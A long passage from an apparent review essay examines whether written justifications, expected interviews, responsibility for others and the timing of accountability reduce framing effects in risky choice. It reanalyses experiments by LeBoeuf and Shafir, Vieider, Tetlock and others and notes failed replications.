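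By a rough calculation, if writing down reasons had halved the framing effect in every problem, there would be only about a one-in-fifty chance that the tax problem failed to show a significant reduction, and about a one-in-five chance that none of the other six problems showed one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brief rationale does not eliminate framing effects in general, and fairly good evidence that it does not halve them, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth.

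### People who enjoy thinking

If framing effects come from too little thought, people who like to think should show smaller ones even when nobody asks them for reasons. Psychologists measure this tendency with the need for cognition scale, on which people rate how far they agree with statements about enjoying and seeking out mental effort. In an experiment by Smith and Levin (1996), people who scored below the median showed a framing effect and those above it did not. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that the high scorers' choices still differed between frames in the usual direction, and that the sample was smaller than their own.

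In their experiment, students' need-for-cognition scores had almost no correlation with how often their choices followed the wording (r = 0.02), and the two did not interact significantly in any of the seven problems.

Writing down reasons may help only people who are inclined to think them through. Simon, Fagley and Halleran (2004), in *Decision framing*, ran two studies on need for cognition and how people process the options. Takemura reports that justifying a decision eliminated the framing effect among people with a high need for cognition but not among those with a low one. The pattern was similar in LeBoeuf and Shafir's election problem, where writing reasons appeared to weaken the framing effect among high scorers and strengthen it among low scorers. However, the combined interaction narrowly missed significance, and their other six problems showed no sign of this pattern. The idea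 is plausible, but it needs a larger test with several problems.

LeBoeuf and Shafir's finding about consistency comes from a second study, in which they gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of the disease and election problems. The disease versions were about 50 minutes apart and the election versions about 25 minutes apart. The programmes and candidates had different names in each version to make the repetition less obvious. No participants had to give reasons.

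| | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice in both disease versions | 65% | 79% |
| Same choice in both election versions | 56% | 68% |
| Consistent on both problems | 33% | 52% |

Among all participants, 25% of those who first read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who first read about deaths. This 32-point gap did not depend on need for cognition.

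Consistency can therefore make a framing effect look much smaller than it is. In the disease problem, 28% of participants changed their choice between versions, 21% in the direction the wording encourages and 7% in the opposite direction. The net effect within individuals was about 14 points, less than half of the 32-point gap between groups that had each seen only one version.

Need for cognition may predict consistency between the two versions of a problem only when people are reminded of the first version. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite a study by Levin and colleagues (2002) that separated the versions by a week. Need for cognition was unrelated to consistency in that study, presumably because people no longer noticed that they were answering the same question.

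### Why the results differ

Chance probably does not explain the whole disagreement. LeBoeuf and Shafir found no significant change in the framing effect on the disease problem, though a reduction of more than about 24 points in their sample would have been significant. Takemura's 1994 sample showed a reduction of about 64 points. If the true effect of writing down reasons were the same in both experiments, results that far apart would occur less than one time in thirty. Journals may also be more willing to publish small experiments with striking results, which would make the early evidence look stronger than it is.

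The experiments also differed in when people wrote. Participants in the Takemura and the Sieck and Yates experiments wrote before deciding. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked for a preference and a rationale in the same sentence, with the preference first, so students could choose and then look for a reason. In Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's experiment, people thought in more complex ways when they wrote before giving an opinion, at least if they expected an audience whose views they didn't know. If order matters in the same way for framing, the request for a rationale may have come too late to influence many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students.

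This explanation fits the results, but none of these researchers tested it by varying the order within one experiment. LeBoeuf and Shafir also regarded their instruction as similar to Takemura's. And Sieck and Yates's memo began from the option people already planned to choose, so some participants must have decided before they started writing.

The content of the reasons may matter more than the order. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, proposed that putting something into words makes it more active in memory and so more influential in the judgment. Writing should then help when the important features of a problem are easy to notice and express. Otherwise, people write about less important features and rely on those instead.

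Sieck and colleagues asked students to judge how well pairs of stories matched. In one story, a hawk gives some of its feathers to a hunter, who then promises never to shoot at hawks again. A second story has the same underlying plot, but is about a country that sells its computers to a hostile neighbour in return for peace. A third has similar characters to the first but a different plot: an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman and later dies from a bolt fitted with them. Some students gave reasons for their ratings, some wrote down a story from memory and some did an unrelated task. Those who gave reasons rated the matches higher than those who did the unrelated task, and were worse at telling a shared plot from a surface resemblance. Those who wrote from memory also gave higher ratings, so recalling and writing seems to have raised ratings even without a request for reasons.

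The 400 deaths in the disease problem are easy to express, but people can easily overlook them when the options are worded as lives saved. Some people do look beyond the wording. Takemura describes a study by Maule (1989) in which 12 people reported their thinking in words, and 5 of them judged the outcomes from more than one starting point in at least one version of the problem.

LeBoeuf and Shafir are more pessimistic. They argue that framing effects come from sincere attitudes rather than carelessness, so further thought from the same starting point only confirms the preference. They compare this to an ambiguous drawing of a cube, which people can see in two ways but not both at once. They also cite research in which the wording affected people just as much when they had a financial incentive to choose well.

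### Later evidence

Later research suggests that this view is too pessimistic about thinking, even if it is right about brief rationales. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* reports a smaller framing effect among people who deliberated more, across three studies of risky choices framed as gains or losses. In some of the choices, one option had a higher expected value, so deliberation could have reduced the effect simply by leading people to the better option. But the effect was also smaller when the two options had the same expected value, as they do in the disease problem. Simonson and Nye's conditions give little reason to expect that reduction.

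However, this result is about deliberation, so it supports requiring written reasons only if the requirement makes people deliberate before they choose.

Writing down reasons seems to improve people's answers on some tasks. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a large online experiment in which Isler and colleagues asked people to explain their answers to a reflection test in at least one sentence. This significantly improved their scores. The questions on reflection tests have a tempting wrong answer, and a person who tries to explain that answer has a good chance of noticing the mistake. In a framing problem, someone explaining why they would rather save 200 people for certain has no such mistake to notice.

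The same paper recommends justification as a neglected way to make people reflect, and states that researchers showed more than thirty years ago that it reduces framing effects in the disease problem. It cites Miller and Fagley, Sieck and Yates, and both of Takemura's experiments. It does not mention LeBoeuf and Shafir's contrary result at that point, and in one of the four studies it cites, people who gave reasons showed a 27-point framing effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir had complained about the same habit in 2003, quoting researchers who treated the benefit of giving a rationale as already demonstrated. Such summaries make the evidence seem much more consistent than it is.

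The paper also credits justification with improving health decisions in a study by Almashat and colleagues and consumer decisions in one by Cheng and colleagues. Almashat and colleagues asked people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. In theory, this is more promising than asking for a rationale, because people can give a rationale made up entirely of arguments for their preferred option, but to list its disadvantages they have to say something bad about it. In the lives-saved version of the disease problem, the obvious disadvantage of the sure programme is that 400 people die.

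Therefore, even if such a list helps, a box labelled "reasons" might not have the same benefit, and listing might be no better than a complete description. Testing this would require an experiment that compares a rationale, a list and a complete description, using both wordings for each.

No meta-analysis appears to have pooled the experiments on written reasons. Takemura cites a meta-analysis of framing effects in general (Kühberger, 1998), which found that their size varied with the characteristics of the problem and how people gave their answers. Comparing experiments that asked for reasons with others that did not is therefore risky. Some experiments included both conditions, but neither Takemura's in 1994 nor LeBoeuf and Shafir's had close to the 400 people per cell needed to detect a 14-point reduction in the framing effect.

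### Writing and confidence

Sieck and Yates's finding that writing increases confidence matters whether or not writing reduces the framing effect. Sieck presents the extra confidence as a benefit, since people are most likely to write about decisions they find difficult. Someone who has to choose anyway may be better off without lingering doubts.

But confidence can rise when judgment gets worse. Sieck and colleagues cite a study by Wilson and LaFleur (1995), in which people predicted whether they would behave in a certain way. Those who first analysed their reasons became more confident in their predictions, but the predictions became less accurate. Sieck and Yates's instruction could easily have raised confidence in a similar way, because it asked people to make the best case for the option they already planned to choose. Writing that case gives a person more arguments for the option and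 may add none against it.

Among Sieck and Yates's participants who wrote down their reasons, choices in the disease problem still differed by 18 points between the two wordings. If that gap is real, some of them would have made the opposite choice had they read the other wording. Their greater confidence is therefore poor evidence that writing stopped the wording from influencing them.

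## Experiments in which people expect to be questioned

An interviewer, unlike a form, can ask an awkward question, such as what happens to the other 400 people. An interview also removes anonymity, and an interviewer who has all the answers on one sheet can easily spot contradictions.

Researchers often treat writing down reasons and expecting to be questioned as the same thing. In *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, Vieider (2008) cites the experiments of Miller and Fagley, Takemura, and Sieck and Yates as evidence that accountability reduces framing effects, but participants in those experiments wrote down their reasons. His own experiment is a better test of the effect of expecting to be questioned.

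### Errors that more thought can correct

Simonson and Nye's 1992 experiments are the source of the prediction that accountability reduces an error if people can tell which answer an evaluator will think more rational, or can find that answer by thinking harder. One of the errors they studied was persisting with a failing course of action after bad news. Vieider does not list their work among the experiments in which accountability reduced a framing effect, so it is more useful here for the prediction's two conditions than as direct evidence.

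Vieider's own experiment included one task that plainly meets the second condition and one that meets it only partly. He recruited 166 volunteers at Erasmus University Rotterdam, with an average age of about 22, and paid each €15. He told about half of them that their answers were confidential and that they should drop the questionnaire in a box on the way out. The others learned before they started that they would take the questionnaire to another room, where an experimenter would interview them about their choices. They did not know the interviewer's views, and this is the kind of accountability that, according to Tetlock's model, should work best.

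Vieider also varied whether the choices involved real money. In the real-money groups, one person in five played out one of their choices. He kept the winners anonymous by giving everyone a random number and having a secretary on a different floor hand over the prizes in sealed envelopes. Otherwise, people playing for money would also have been easier to identify, and he could not have separated the effect of money from the effect of being identifiable.

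In the task with correct answers, people chose six times between drawing one chip from a bag and drawing several chips from another bag, with a €20 prize for drawing only red. For example, a single draw from a bag with 10 red and 10 green chips wins half the time, while seven draws from a bag with 18 red and 2 green, putting each chip back, win about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The single draw was the better choice in all six problems, although the other option looks better because each draw is very likely to be red.

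| | Average number of worse options chosen, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Anonymous, hypothetical | 3.42 |
| Anonymous, real money | 4.05 |
| Interview, hypothetical | 2.49 |
| Interview, real money | 2.90 |

People who expected an interview did clearly better (p = 0.0006). Seventeen of them got all six right, compared with two of the anonymous participants. Real money made people do slightly worse (p = 0.044). So expecting an interview can improve decisions substantially when the right answer can be found by calculation.

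### Both wordings on one page

The framing task used money instead of lives:

- In the gain version, people received €20 and chose between another €5 for sure and a 25% chance of another €20.
- In the loss version, they received €40 and chose between giving up €15 for sure and a 75% chance of losing €20.

In both versions, the sure option leaves a person with €25, and the gamble leaves them with €40 a quarter of the time and €20 otherwise. The gamble also averages €25 (0.25 × €40 + 0.75 × €20). People have to add the initial gift to what follows to see that the versions are equivalent.

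Vieider printed both versions on the same page to encourage people to compare them. He then counted preference reversals, in which a person took the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other. A typical reversal fits the usual framing effect, with the person taking the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. In an opposite reversal, the person takes the gamble in the gain version and the sure option in the loss version.

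| | People | Reversals | Typical | Opposite | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, hypothetical | 43 | 24 (56%) | 18 | 6 | 28 points |
| Anonymous, real money | 42 | 22 (52%) | 15 | 7 | 19 points |
| Interview, hypothetical | 43 | 17 (40%) | 14 | 3 | 26 points |
| Interview, real money | 38 | 14 (37%) | 6 | 8 | −5 points |

In the two money conditions combined, 54% of anonymous participants reversed, compared with 38% of those expecting an interview (p = 0.041). The 95% confidence interval for this 16-point difference runs from about 1 to 31 points, so the true reduction could be large or negligible. The reduction is not significant in either condition alone. Vieider calls both differences marginally significant, but his p-values of 0.066 and 0.083 are one-sided, and the usual two-sided test would double them.

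Money made almost no difference to the rate of reversals, which was 48% in the hypothetical groups and 45% in the real-money groups (p = 0.73). An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows of the table would have seen reversals fall from 56% to 37% and might have attributed the drop to money. Vieider argues that many experiments on financial incentives have this flaw, because researchers who pay participants for their choices often also learn the participants' identities.

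People who expected an interview took almost seven minutes longer on the questionnaire, which suggests that they put in more effort. But the questionnaire also included the chip problems, which take some arithmetic, and they may have spent some of the time rehearsing what to say.

Vieider's experiment cannot separate the effect of questioning from the effect of losing anonymity. He notes that asking people for their names and addresses can be enough to make them feel accountable. He also did not include a group that only wrote down reasons. He reports that the reduction in reversals was about as large as the one Takemura found in 1993 when people saw both frames. Comparing separate experiments provides only weak evidence, but this comparison gives no sign that an interview works much better than writing down reasons.

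### Fewer reversals, but how much less framing?

The last column of the table is calculated from the counts in Vieider's paper, which doesn't report it directly. People who choose consistently add nothing to the gap between the two versions, and each opposite reversal cancels a typical one, so the framing effect is the number of typical reversals minus the number of opposite ones, divided by the number of people. In the first row, this is (18 − 6)/43, or 28 percentage points.

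Measured this way, the framing effect was about 24 points among anonymous participants and 11 points among those expecting an interview. The reduction is about 12 points with a standard error of about 10, so it could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.22). With groups of this size, even the complete disappearance of a 24-point effect would have been hard to detect reliably. Expecting an interview barely changed the framing effect when the choices were hypothetical (28 points versus 26). Almost all of the reduction comes from the real-money groups, but they are too small to show that expecting an interview reduces the framing effect only when money is at stake.

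The result for money also changes. The framing effect was about 27 points in the hypothetical groups and 8 points in the real-money groups, a reduction of 19 points (p ≈ 0.06). Vieider found that people playing for real money were much more likely to take the sure option in the loss version (p = 0.0003), with no clear change in the gain version. About as many people reversed their choices with real money, but fewer did so in the typical direction and more in the opposite one, which narrowed the gap between the versions. A count of reversals therefore suggests that accountability helped and money did not, but the framing effect gives at least as much reason to think that money helped. The experiment is too small to settle whether either did.

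Accountability mainly reduced typical reversals, which fell from 33 among 85 anonymous participants to 20 among 81 accountable ones. This is encouraging because the wording produces these reversals, though again the numbers are small. Vieider writes that accountability reduced opposite reversals too, but they hardly changed, from 13 to 11, and with real money they rose from 7 to 8.

Some of the reversals probably had little to do with the wording. The two options have the same average value, so many people may not have cared which they got. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would reverse half the time, and the anonymous participants reversed slightly more often than that. Expecting an interview may have made people answer more carefully without necessarily making them less susceptible to framing.

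### Why consistency is an easier test

When people see both versions on one page, they can tell that contradicting themselves will look bad, which meets Simonson and Nye's first condition. They can stay consistent by giving the same answer twice, without working out which option they would prefer if neither wording had influenced them.

A person who sees only the loss version has no second answer to reconcile with the first. If the interviewer asked why they preferred to gamble, they could reasonably reply, "I didn't want to give up €15." We therefore can't infer much from Vieider's result about whether expecting an interview would have made this person less likely to gamble. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people who enjoy thinking were more consistent but no less influenced by the first wording, which is a good reason to treat consistency and the influence of the first wording as separate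 questions.

Vieider analysed each version separately. Accountability had no significant effect on choices in the gain version (p = 0.54) or the loss version (p = 0.23). The only hint of an effect was that accountable people gambled less in the loss version when playing for real money (p = 0.078). This analysis is not a true between-subjects test, because everyone had both versions in front of them.

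Some typical reversals may also not be errors. Frisch distinguishes true framing effects from pseudo framing effects, in which a person who compares the two situations directly still thinks they should be treated differently. Someone might say that losing part of a €40 gift is more unpleasant than receiving a smaller gift, and that this difference matters even though the final sums are the same. An interviewer could distinguish mistakes from deliberate reversals by asking about the contradiction. Some of the 20 accountable people who still made a typical reversal may have been ready to defend it.

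### Does accountability reduce loss aversion?

If accountability reduces framing effects when people see only one version, it presumably weakens some process that produces them. *The effect of accountability on loss aversion* (Vieider, 2009) seemed to provide evidence of this. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, so that people turn down a coin toss that would win or lose them €10. Vieider reported that people who expected to justify their decisions were less loss averse. He proposed that accountability makes people think harder, which restrains their emotional reaction to losing.

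Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2012), in *Risk-taking for others under accountability*, similarly found that among people making risky decisions that affected both themselves and a passive recipient, those who had to justify their choices were significantly less loss averse.

Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible for Vieider's 2009 result. In two experiments, neither had any effect on loss aversion. A third experiment closely matched the original's materials, procedures and instructions, with almost twice as many people, and again found no effect. A Bayesian test, which compares how well the data fit with there being an effect or not, gave what they call substantial evidence for no effect. By the usual convention, that means the results were at least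 three times as likely if accountability made no difference as if it did.

This is much stronger evidence than one small study failing to reach significance, and it leaves little reason to rely on the 2009 finding. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt to confirm another effect of accountability, that process and outcome accountability affect commitment to losing projects differently.

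The failed replication does not directly contradict the 2008 result on reversals, because someone can notice that two problems are the same without feeling differently about losses. But the reversal result comes from the same researcher, relies on the same explanation and has a p-value just below 0.05, so it also needs a larger replication.

Even if accountability did reduce loss aversion, it might not change the framing effect. In prospect theory, the extra weight on losses cancels out when both options involve only losses, as in the loss versions of the disease problem and Vieider's problem.

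The 2012 experiment is more informative on this point. A later paper, *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2015), explains that having to justify choices in that experiment reduced loss aversion but did not affect other parts of people's attitudes to risk. Prospect theory uses those other parts, such as the flattening of the value curve, to explain the disease problem, so the experiment did not show that accountability changes the attitudes behind this kind of framing effect.

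An interview could still help in other ways, such as by getting people to fill in missing information, as DeKay's complete descriptions did for them, or to try describing the problem differently. But the argument that accountability reduces framing effects by calming an emotional reaction to losses has lost most of its experimental support.

### Responsibility for other people

People who have to explain a decision are often also responsible for someone else's money or safety. That responsibility may change their choices on its own, even if nobody asks any questions. Pahlke and colleagues studied the effect of this responsibility in two experiments in Munich.

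In the first experiment, 48 people made 40 choices for themselves alone, and another 48 made the same choices for themselves and an anonymous recipient who received the same payoff. Most choices were between a safe amount and an even chance of a better or worse result. In a typical gain problem, people could take €6 or an even chance of €12 or nothing. In the matching loss problem, they could take a certain loss of €6 or an even chance of losing €12 or nothing.

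Responsibility made people about 8 percentage points more likely to choose the safe option when all the outcomes were gains. For losses, responsible people were about 3 points less likely to choose the safe option, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two effects, about 10 points, was statistically significant.

If responsibility worked the same way in a framing problem, it would widen the gap between the wordings. In the meta-analysis that Kühberger cites, 63% of people took the sure gain and 41% took the sure loss. Adding 8 points to the first figure and subtracting 3 from the second gives 71% and 38%, so the framing effect would grow from 22 points to about 33. An official deciding for the public would become more cautious after reading that 200 people would be saved, but no more cautious, and perhaps slightly bolder, after reading that 400 would die.

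This is an extrapolation, because Pahlke and colleagues gave people real gains and losses, not two descriptions of the same outcome. It holds only if the word "saved" makes people treat an outcome like an actual gain. Prospect theory assumes this, but rival explanations such as fuzzy-trace theory do not.

The recipients' opinions followed a similar pattern. They saw each choice and recorded whether they were satisfied with it, but the decision-makers never learned the ratings. For gains, they were satisfied with 87% of safe choices and 59% of risky ones, compared with 72% and 60% for losses. A decision-maker trying to please the recipient would therefore have had much more reason to choose the safe option for gains than for losses.

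One explanation of the extra caution for gains is a social rule that people should be careful with other people's money. The second experiment tested this with 120 decision-makers, who chose between sure amounts and either a 90% or a 10% chance of winning €10. Under this rule, people responsible for other people's money should be more cautious in both cases. They were more cautious about the 90% chance, though the evidence for this was weaker than in the first experiment. With the 10% chance, they leaned towards taking more risk, and the difference between the two effects was significant.

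Pahlke and colleagues conclude that responsibility exaggerates people's existing attitudes to risk. Most people are cautious about likely gains and willing to gamble on unlikely ones, and responsibility seems to strengthen both tendencies. If that is right, responsibility would strengthen the tendencies that produce the usual framing effect rather than make decisions more rational. However, the disease problem offers a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, which lies between the 10% and 50% chances that Pahlke and colleagues tested, so their results don't clearly predict how much more cautious people would become.

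Other researchers have found different patterns. Humphrey and Renner (2011), in *The Social Costs of Responsibility*, found no evidence that responsibility for other people's money changes attitudes to risk. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson and colleagues ran a large experiment on a random sample of the Danish population. Participants made the same choices for others as for themselves when losses were impossible, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. Pahlke and colleagues, by contrast, found the clearest change in choices involving only gains.

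Ziegler and Tunney (2015) found that framing a choice as a gain or a loss had less effect on people deciding for someone else, mainly because they took more risk in the gain version. The Munich participants were more cautious when deciding for others, but that experiment didn't vary the frame. Responsibility could therefore widen the framing effect in some situations and narrow it in others. The payoffs may explain part of the disagreement, since the Munich participants shared the result with the recipient, and people may take more risk when they have nothing of their own at stake.

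Making people justify decisions they make for others has not produced a clear pattern either. The thesis *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others* describes two simulations in which some people decided for another participant and half of all participants had to justify their decisions. One involved choosing crops to maximise earnings, and the other involved deciding when to salt roads to minimise losses. In the road-salting simulation, having to justify decisions made people less cautious when they were deciding for a stranger. The meta-analysis *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others* found too few accountability studies to combine. In two that it describes, people took less risk for others when the recipient would learn of the choice or when the experimenter made them accountable. Both used investment tasks, and even a reliable shift towards caution in such tasks would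 not show whether accountability makes the two wordings of a framing problem produce more similar choices.

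## When people learn that they must justify themselves

Vieider told people about the interview before they saw the problems. Most researchers who test whether accountability reduces a bias now do the same. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Sluga explains that they do so because earlier research suggested that accountability works best when people know about it in advance. These researchers therefore assume that early notice matters without testing it. The evidence that it matters comes mostly from a few experiments in the 1980s, none of which involved framing.

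### Before or after seeing the evidence

In 1983, Tetlock gave people evidence from a murder trial and asked them to judge whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the evidence against the defendant first, and others read the favourable evidence first. People tend to give too much weight to what they read first (a primacy effect), so the two groups can reach different verdicts from the same facts. Expecting to justify the verdict removed this effect. However, Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's 1985 essay, notes that this helped only people who knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) add in *Accountability* that being accountable improved people's memory of the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they read.

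Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, tested the effect of timing in a different task. They showed people how real test-takers had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same test-takers' answers to 16 more. One group was anonymous, another learned before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing those answers. The group with early notice formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted their answers more accurately and had more realistic confidence in their predictions than either of the other groups.

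In both experiments, even the late notice came before people gave their answers. They could have reconsidered what they had read and changed their minds, but the notice did not remove their bias. So telling people before they decide may not be early enough.

Timing may matter for at least two reasons. People who expect to justify themselves may pay more attention to inconsistent evidence as they read, whereas people who find out later have only their overall impression to work with. Or people may privately settle on a view while reading, and late notice then makes them defend it. Tetlock and Boettger report that more complex thinking accounted for the improvements in Tetlock and Kim's experiment, which fits the first explanation slightly better. A chance to reread the material should help under the first explanation but do little under the second.

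### Before or after taking a position

In Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's 1989 experiment, everyone who faced a discussion was told about it early, and they differed only in whether they wrote down their thoughts before or after giving an opinion. Those who wrote afterwards had already committed themselves fairly publicly, because they had signed their names and knew their discussion partner would see their answers.

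Their notes illustrate bolstering. Most participants were liberal, and those who gave their opinions first listed an average of 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 among those who wrote their thoughts first. Their thoughts also matched their opinions more closely, with a correlation of 0.74 between the number of liberal thoughts and how liberal the opinion was, compared with 0.60 among those who wrote first.

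This happened even without an audience. Anonymous participants listed an average of 1.75 liberal thoughts if they wrote their thoughts first and 2.26 if they wrote them afterwards, a difference at least as large as among people facing someone with unknown views (1.64 and 2.08). Tetlock and colleagues also measured one-sidedness as the share of thoughts on the more common side. Among those who gave their opinions first, this share was 0.86 for anonymous people and 0.88 for people with an unknown audience. Having an audience made people's thoughts simpler after they had committed themselves, but hardly more one-sided. A form that asks for a decision and then for reasons may therefore collect mostly supporting arguments, even if nobody will read it.

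There is less evidence on people who learn only after choosing that they are accountable. The best-known study is a business simulation by Fox and Staw (1979), in which people decided how much more to spend on a policy that was already failing. They committed the most money when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. According to Psych Safety's summary of his 1985 essay, Tetlock gave only "reasons to suppose" that accountability after a decision makes many biases worse. The prediction is plausible, but these experiments do not test whether it holds for framing effects.

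### Three moments in a framing problem

The disease problem shows what notice could change at each stage.

A health official who knows before reading the description that the choice must be justified can check each sentence while reading it. On reaching "200 people will be saved", the official may ask what happens to the rest before starting to think of the 200 as a gain. Accountability could stop the wording from setting the reference point only at this stage. But expecting questions about the choice doesn't by itself give the official a reason to distrust the description, and a more attentive reader may just absorb the wording more thoroughly.

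If the official learns of the need to justify the choice after reading the problem but before choosing, the wording has probably already led them to start from 600 deaths or from none. They can still calculate the missing number and reconsider. The problem is only a few sentences long, so it is easy to reread, whereas someone judging a trial may have to rely on memory. But rereading the lives-saved version means seeing the word "saved" again. Extra time may help. It may have done so in Sieck and Yates's experiment, where the framing effect shrank only after 50 minutes with the problem.

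Another person could also supply the missing description at this stage. In his 1985 essay, Tetlock recommended research on multiple advocacy, in which people from different parts of an organisation argue for different options while the leaders keep their own views to themselves. Someone arguing for the gamble would have a strong incentive to mention that 400 people will die under the sure programme, so the official would see both descriptions without having to think of the second one.

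Telling people after they have chosen that they must justify their choice matters only if they later see the options described the other way. An official who has just written a defence of the sure programme may then look for reasons why the 400 deaths do not matter, whereas someone who had not written one might change sides.

### Would early notice reduce a framing effect?

No published experiment appears to have varied both when people learn that they must justify a decision and whether the options are worded as gains or losses. The case for telling people early therefore depends on how similar framing effects are to the biases that Tetlock studied.

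The primacy effect is fairly similar to a framing effect. The murder-trial evidence was the same in either order, just as the two versions of the disease problem describe the same programmes, yet in both cases the presentation changes people's judgments. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) argued that primacy effects, ethnic stereotyping and anchoring (the pull of a number on people's estimates) all occur because people settle on a judgment and become less aware of the alternatives. If they are right and framing works in the same way, telling people early that they must justify themselves should reduce framing effects too.

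But a juror who reads carefully will find the evidence for the other side in the file, whereas the lives-saved version leaves out the 400 deaths. Learning early that they must justify a decision seems to make people use more of the information they have, which helps less when an important part is missing.

Tetlock and Boettger similarly point out that the experiments in which accountability had reduced bias all used tasks where more complex thinking was likely to help. In their own experiment, 160 students made predictions about other people, such as the grades of a student called Robert. Students who knew that Robert studied 3 hours a week, or 31, made fairly extreme predictions. Irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis, made the predictions more moderate, and accountability strengthened this effect. Accountable students used more of the information they were given but were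 no better at judging whether it was useful. People may likewise not realise that they should ignore how a choice is worded.

This suggests that telling people early that they must justify their choice would work better with complete descriptions, since a careful reader would then see both the good and the bad side of each option. However, in DeKay's data, complete descriptions had already cut the framing effect to about 10 points, so there would be less to remove.

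The framing experiments provide a little indirect evidence about timing. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students gave a rationale for every choice or for none, so after the first problem or two, those giving rationales presumably began each new problem expecting to give another. The framing effects remained, so late notice is unlikely to be the whole explanation for that result. But these students did not expect anyone to question them, whereas the people in Tetlock's experiments did. Vieider's participants had both early notice and an interviewer, but his experiment was too small to show whether the framing effect shrank.

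If people will have to justify a decision anyway, telling them early is still better, because it takes no extra effort and telling them late has worked less well. But there is no good reason to expect early notice to eliminate framing effects the way it eliminated the primacy effect.

An experiment could settle the question fairly easily. It would give people one of the two wordings and vary when they learn that they must justify their choice, either before they read the problem, after they read it but before they choose, or after they choose. The last group could serve as the control, since they would learn too late for it to affect their choice. About 400 people for each combination of wording and timing, or 2,400 in all, would be enough to detect a 14-point difference in the framing effect between any two of the three groups.

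### Justifying the process or the outcome

What people have to justify may also matter. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways to stop people from investing more in a failing project. Deciding whether to invest more resembles the lives-lost version of the disease problem, since stopping makes the loss certain and continuing is a gamble on recovering it.

Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, describe the six methods that Simonson and Staw tested. Three of them reduced further investment after bad news:

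- setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them
- making a bad outcome less threatening
- telling people that evaluators would judge how they made the decision

Telling people that evaluators would judge the outcome increased their investment in a failing project. Asking them to outline the advantages and disadvantages of every option before deciding was not among the methods that reduced it. This suggests that listing pros and cons may not reduce framing effects either, although people deciding about a failing project also have a past decision to defend, unlike people answering the disease problem.

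The instructions, as Pala and colleagues quote them, also differed in that only the outcome condition singled out the first decision. People in that condition expected an evaluation of their "initial investment decisions", which they had already made when the bad news arrived. So part of the difference in results may have come from asking one group to justify a past choice, which encourages bolstering, and not from the focus on outcomes.

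The results also failed to replicate. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) originally planned to study the effect of being accountable for both process and outcome (*Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*). Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, but they did not find the same effects. They then ran a second experiment with more people and stronger accountability instructions, and again neither kind of accountability had an effect. These two failures are a good reason not to rely on the 1992 result, especially since the changes in the second experiment should have made an effect easier to find.

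Even the bias that Simonson and Staw were trying to reduce may be less reliable than it once seemed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for Staw's 1976 finding that people put more money into a failing investment when they were personally responsible for it.

Other experiments have generally favoured process accountability. Sluga reviews about a dozen comparisons, on subjects including negotiation, auditing and judging job candidates, and in most of them people performed better when they had to justify their process. But Sluga notes that researchers have almost never tried to replicate these studies independently.

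Outcome accountability also meant different things in different experiments. In some, people had to write a report defending their results. In others, they explained nothing and knew only that someone would judge how well they did. In the second type, an apparent benefit of process accountability could come just from having to explain oneself.

Researchers disagree about why process accountability would help. One idea is that people find it stressful to answer for outcomes, which they can't fully control. Sluga found only one study that measured stress, and the levels were similar under both kinds of accountability. Another idea is that process accountability makes people look at more information. An eye-tracking study supported this, but an earlier study that recorded which information people looked up found no difference.

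In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock compared people's reactions to clear and narrow wins, and to clear and narrow losses. The reactions differed more among people who were accountable for their process than among people who were accountable only for results. This is not a framing effect, because a near miss is real information about what happened. But the wording of the disease problem also affects choices by changing what people compare an outcome with, and process accountability apparently made people more sensitive to such comparisons.

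### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) argued that "accountability is no panacea" for failures in intelligence work, and that any reform would need careful field trials. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to such a trial. It compared process and outcome accountability over ten months in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

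Chang and colleagues asked 1,850 mostly well-educated volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test or a case of Ebola in the European Union. The volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, update their forecasts and write down their reasons. After giving them all the same 90-minute training in forecasting, the researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for the quality of their process or for both equally.

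They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast scores 0.5 and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The table gives the scores for the average forecast of each group.

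| What forecasters had to answer for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

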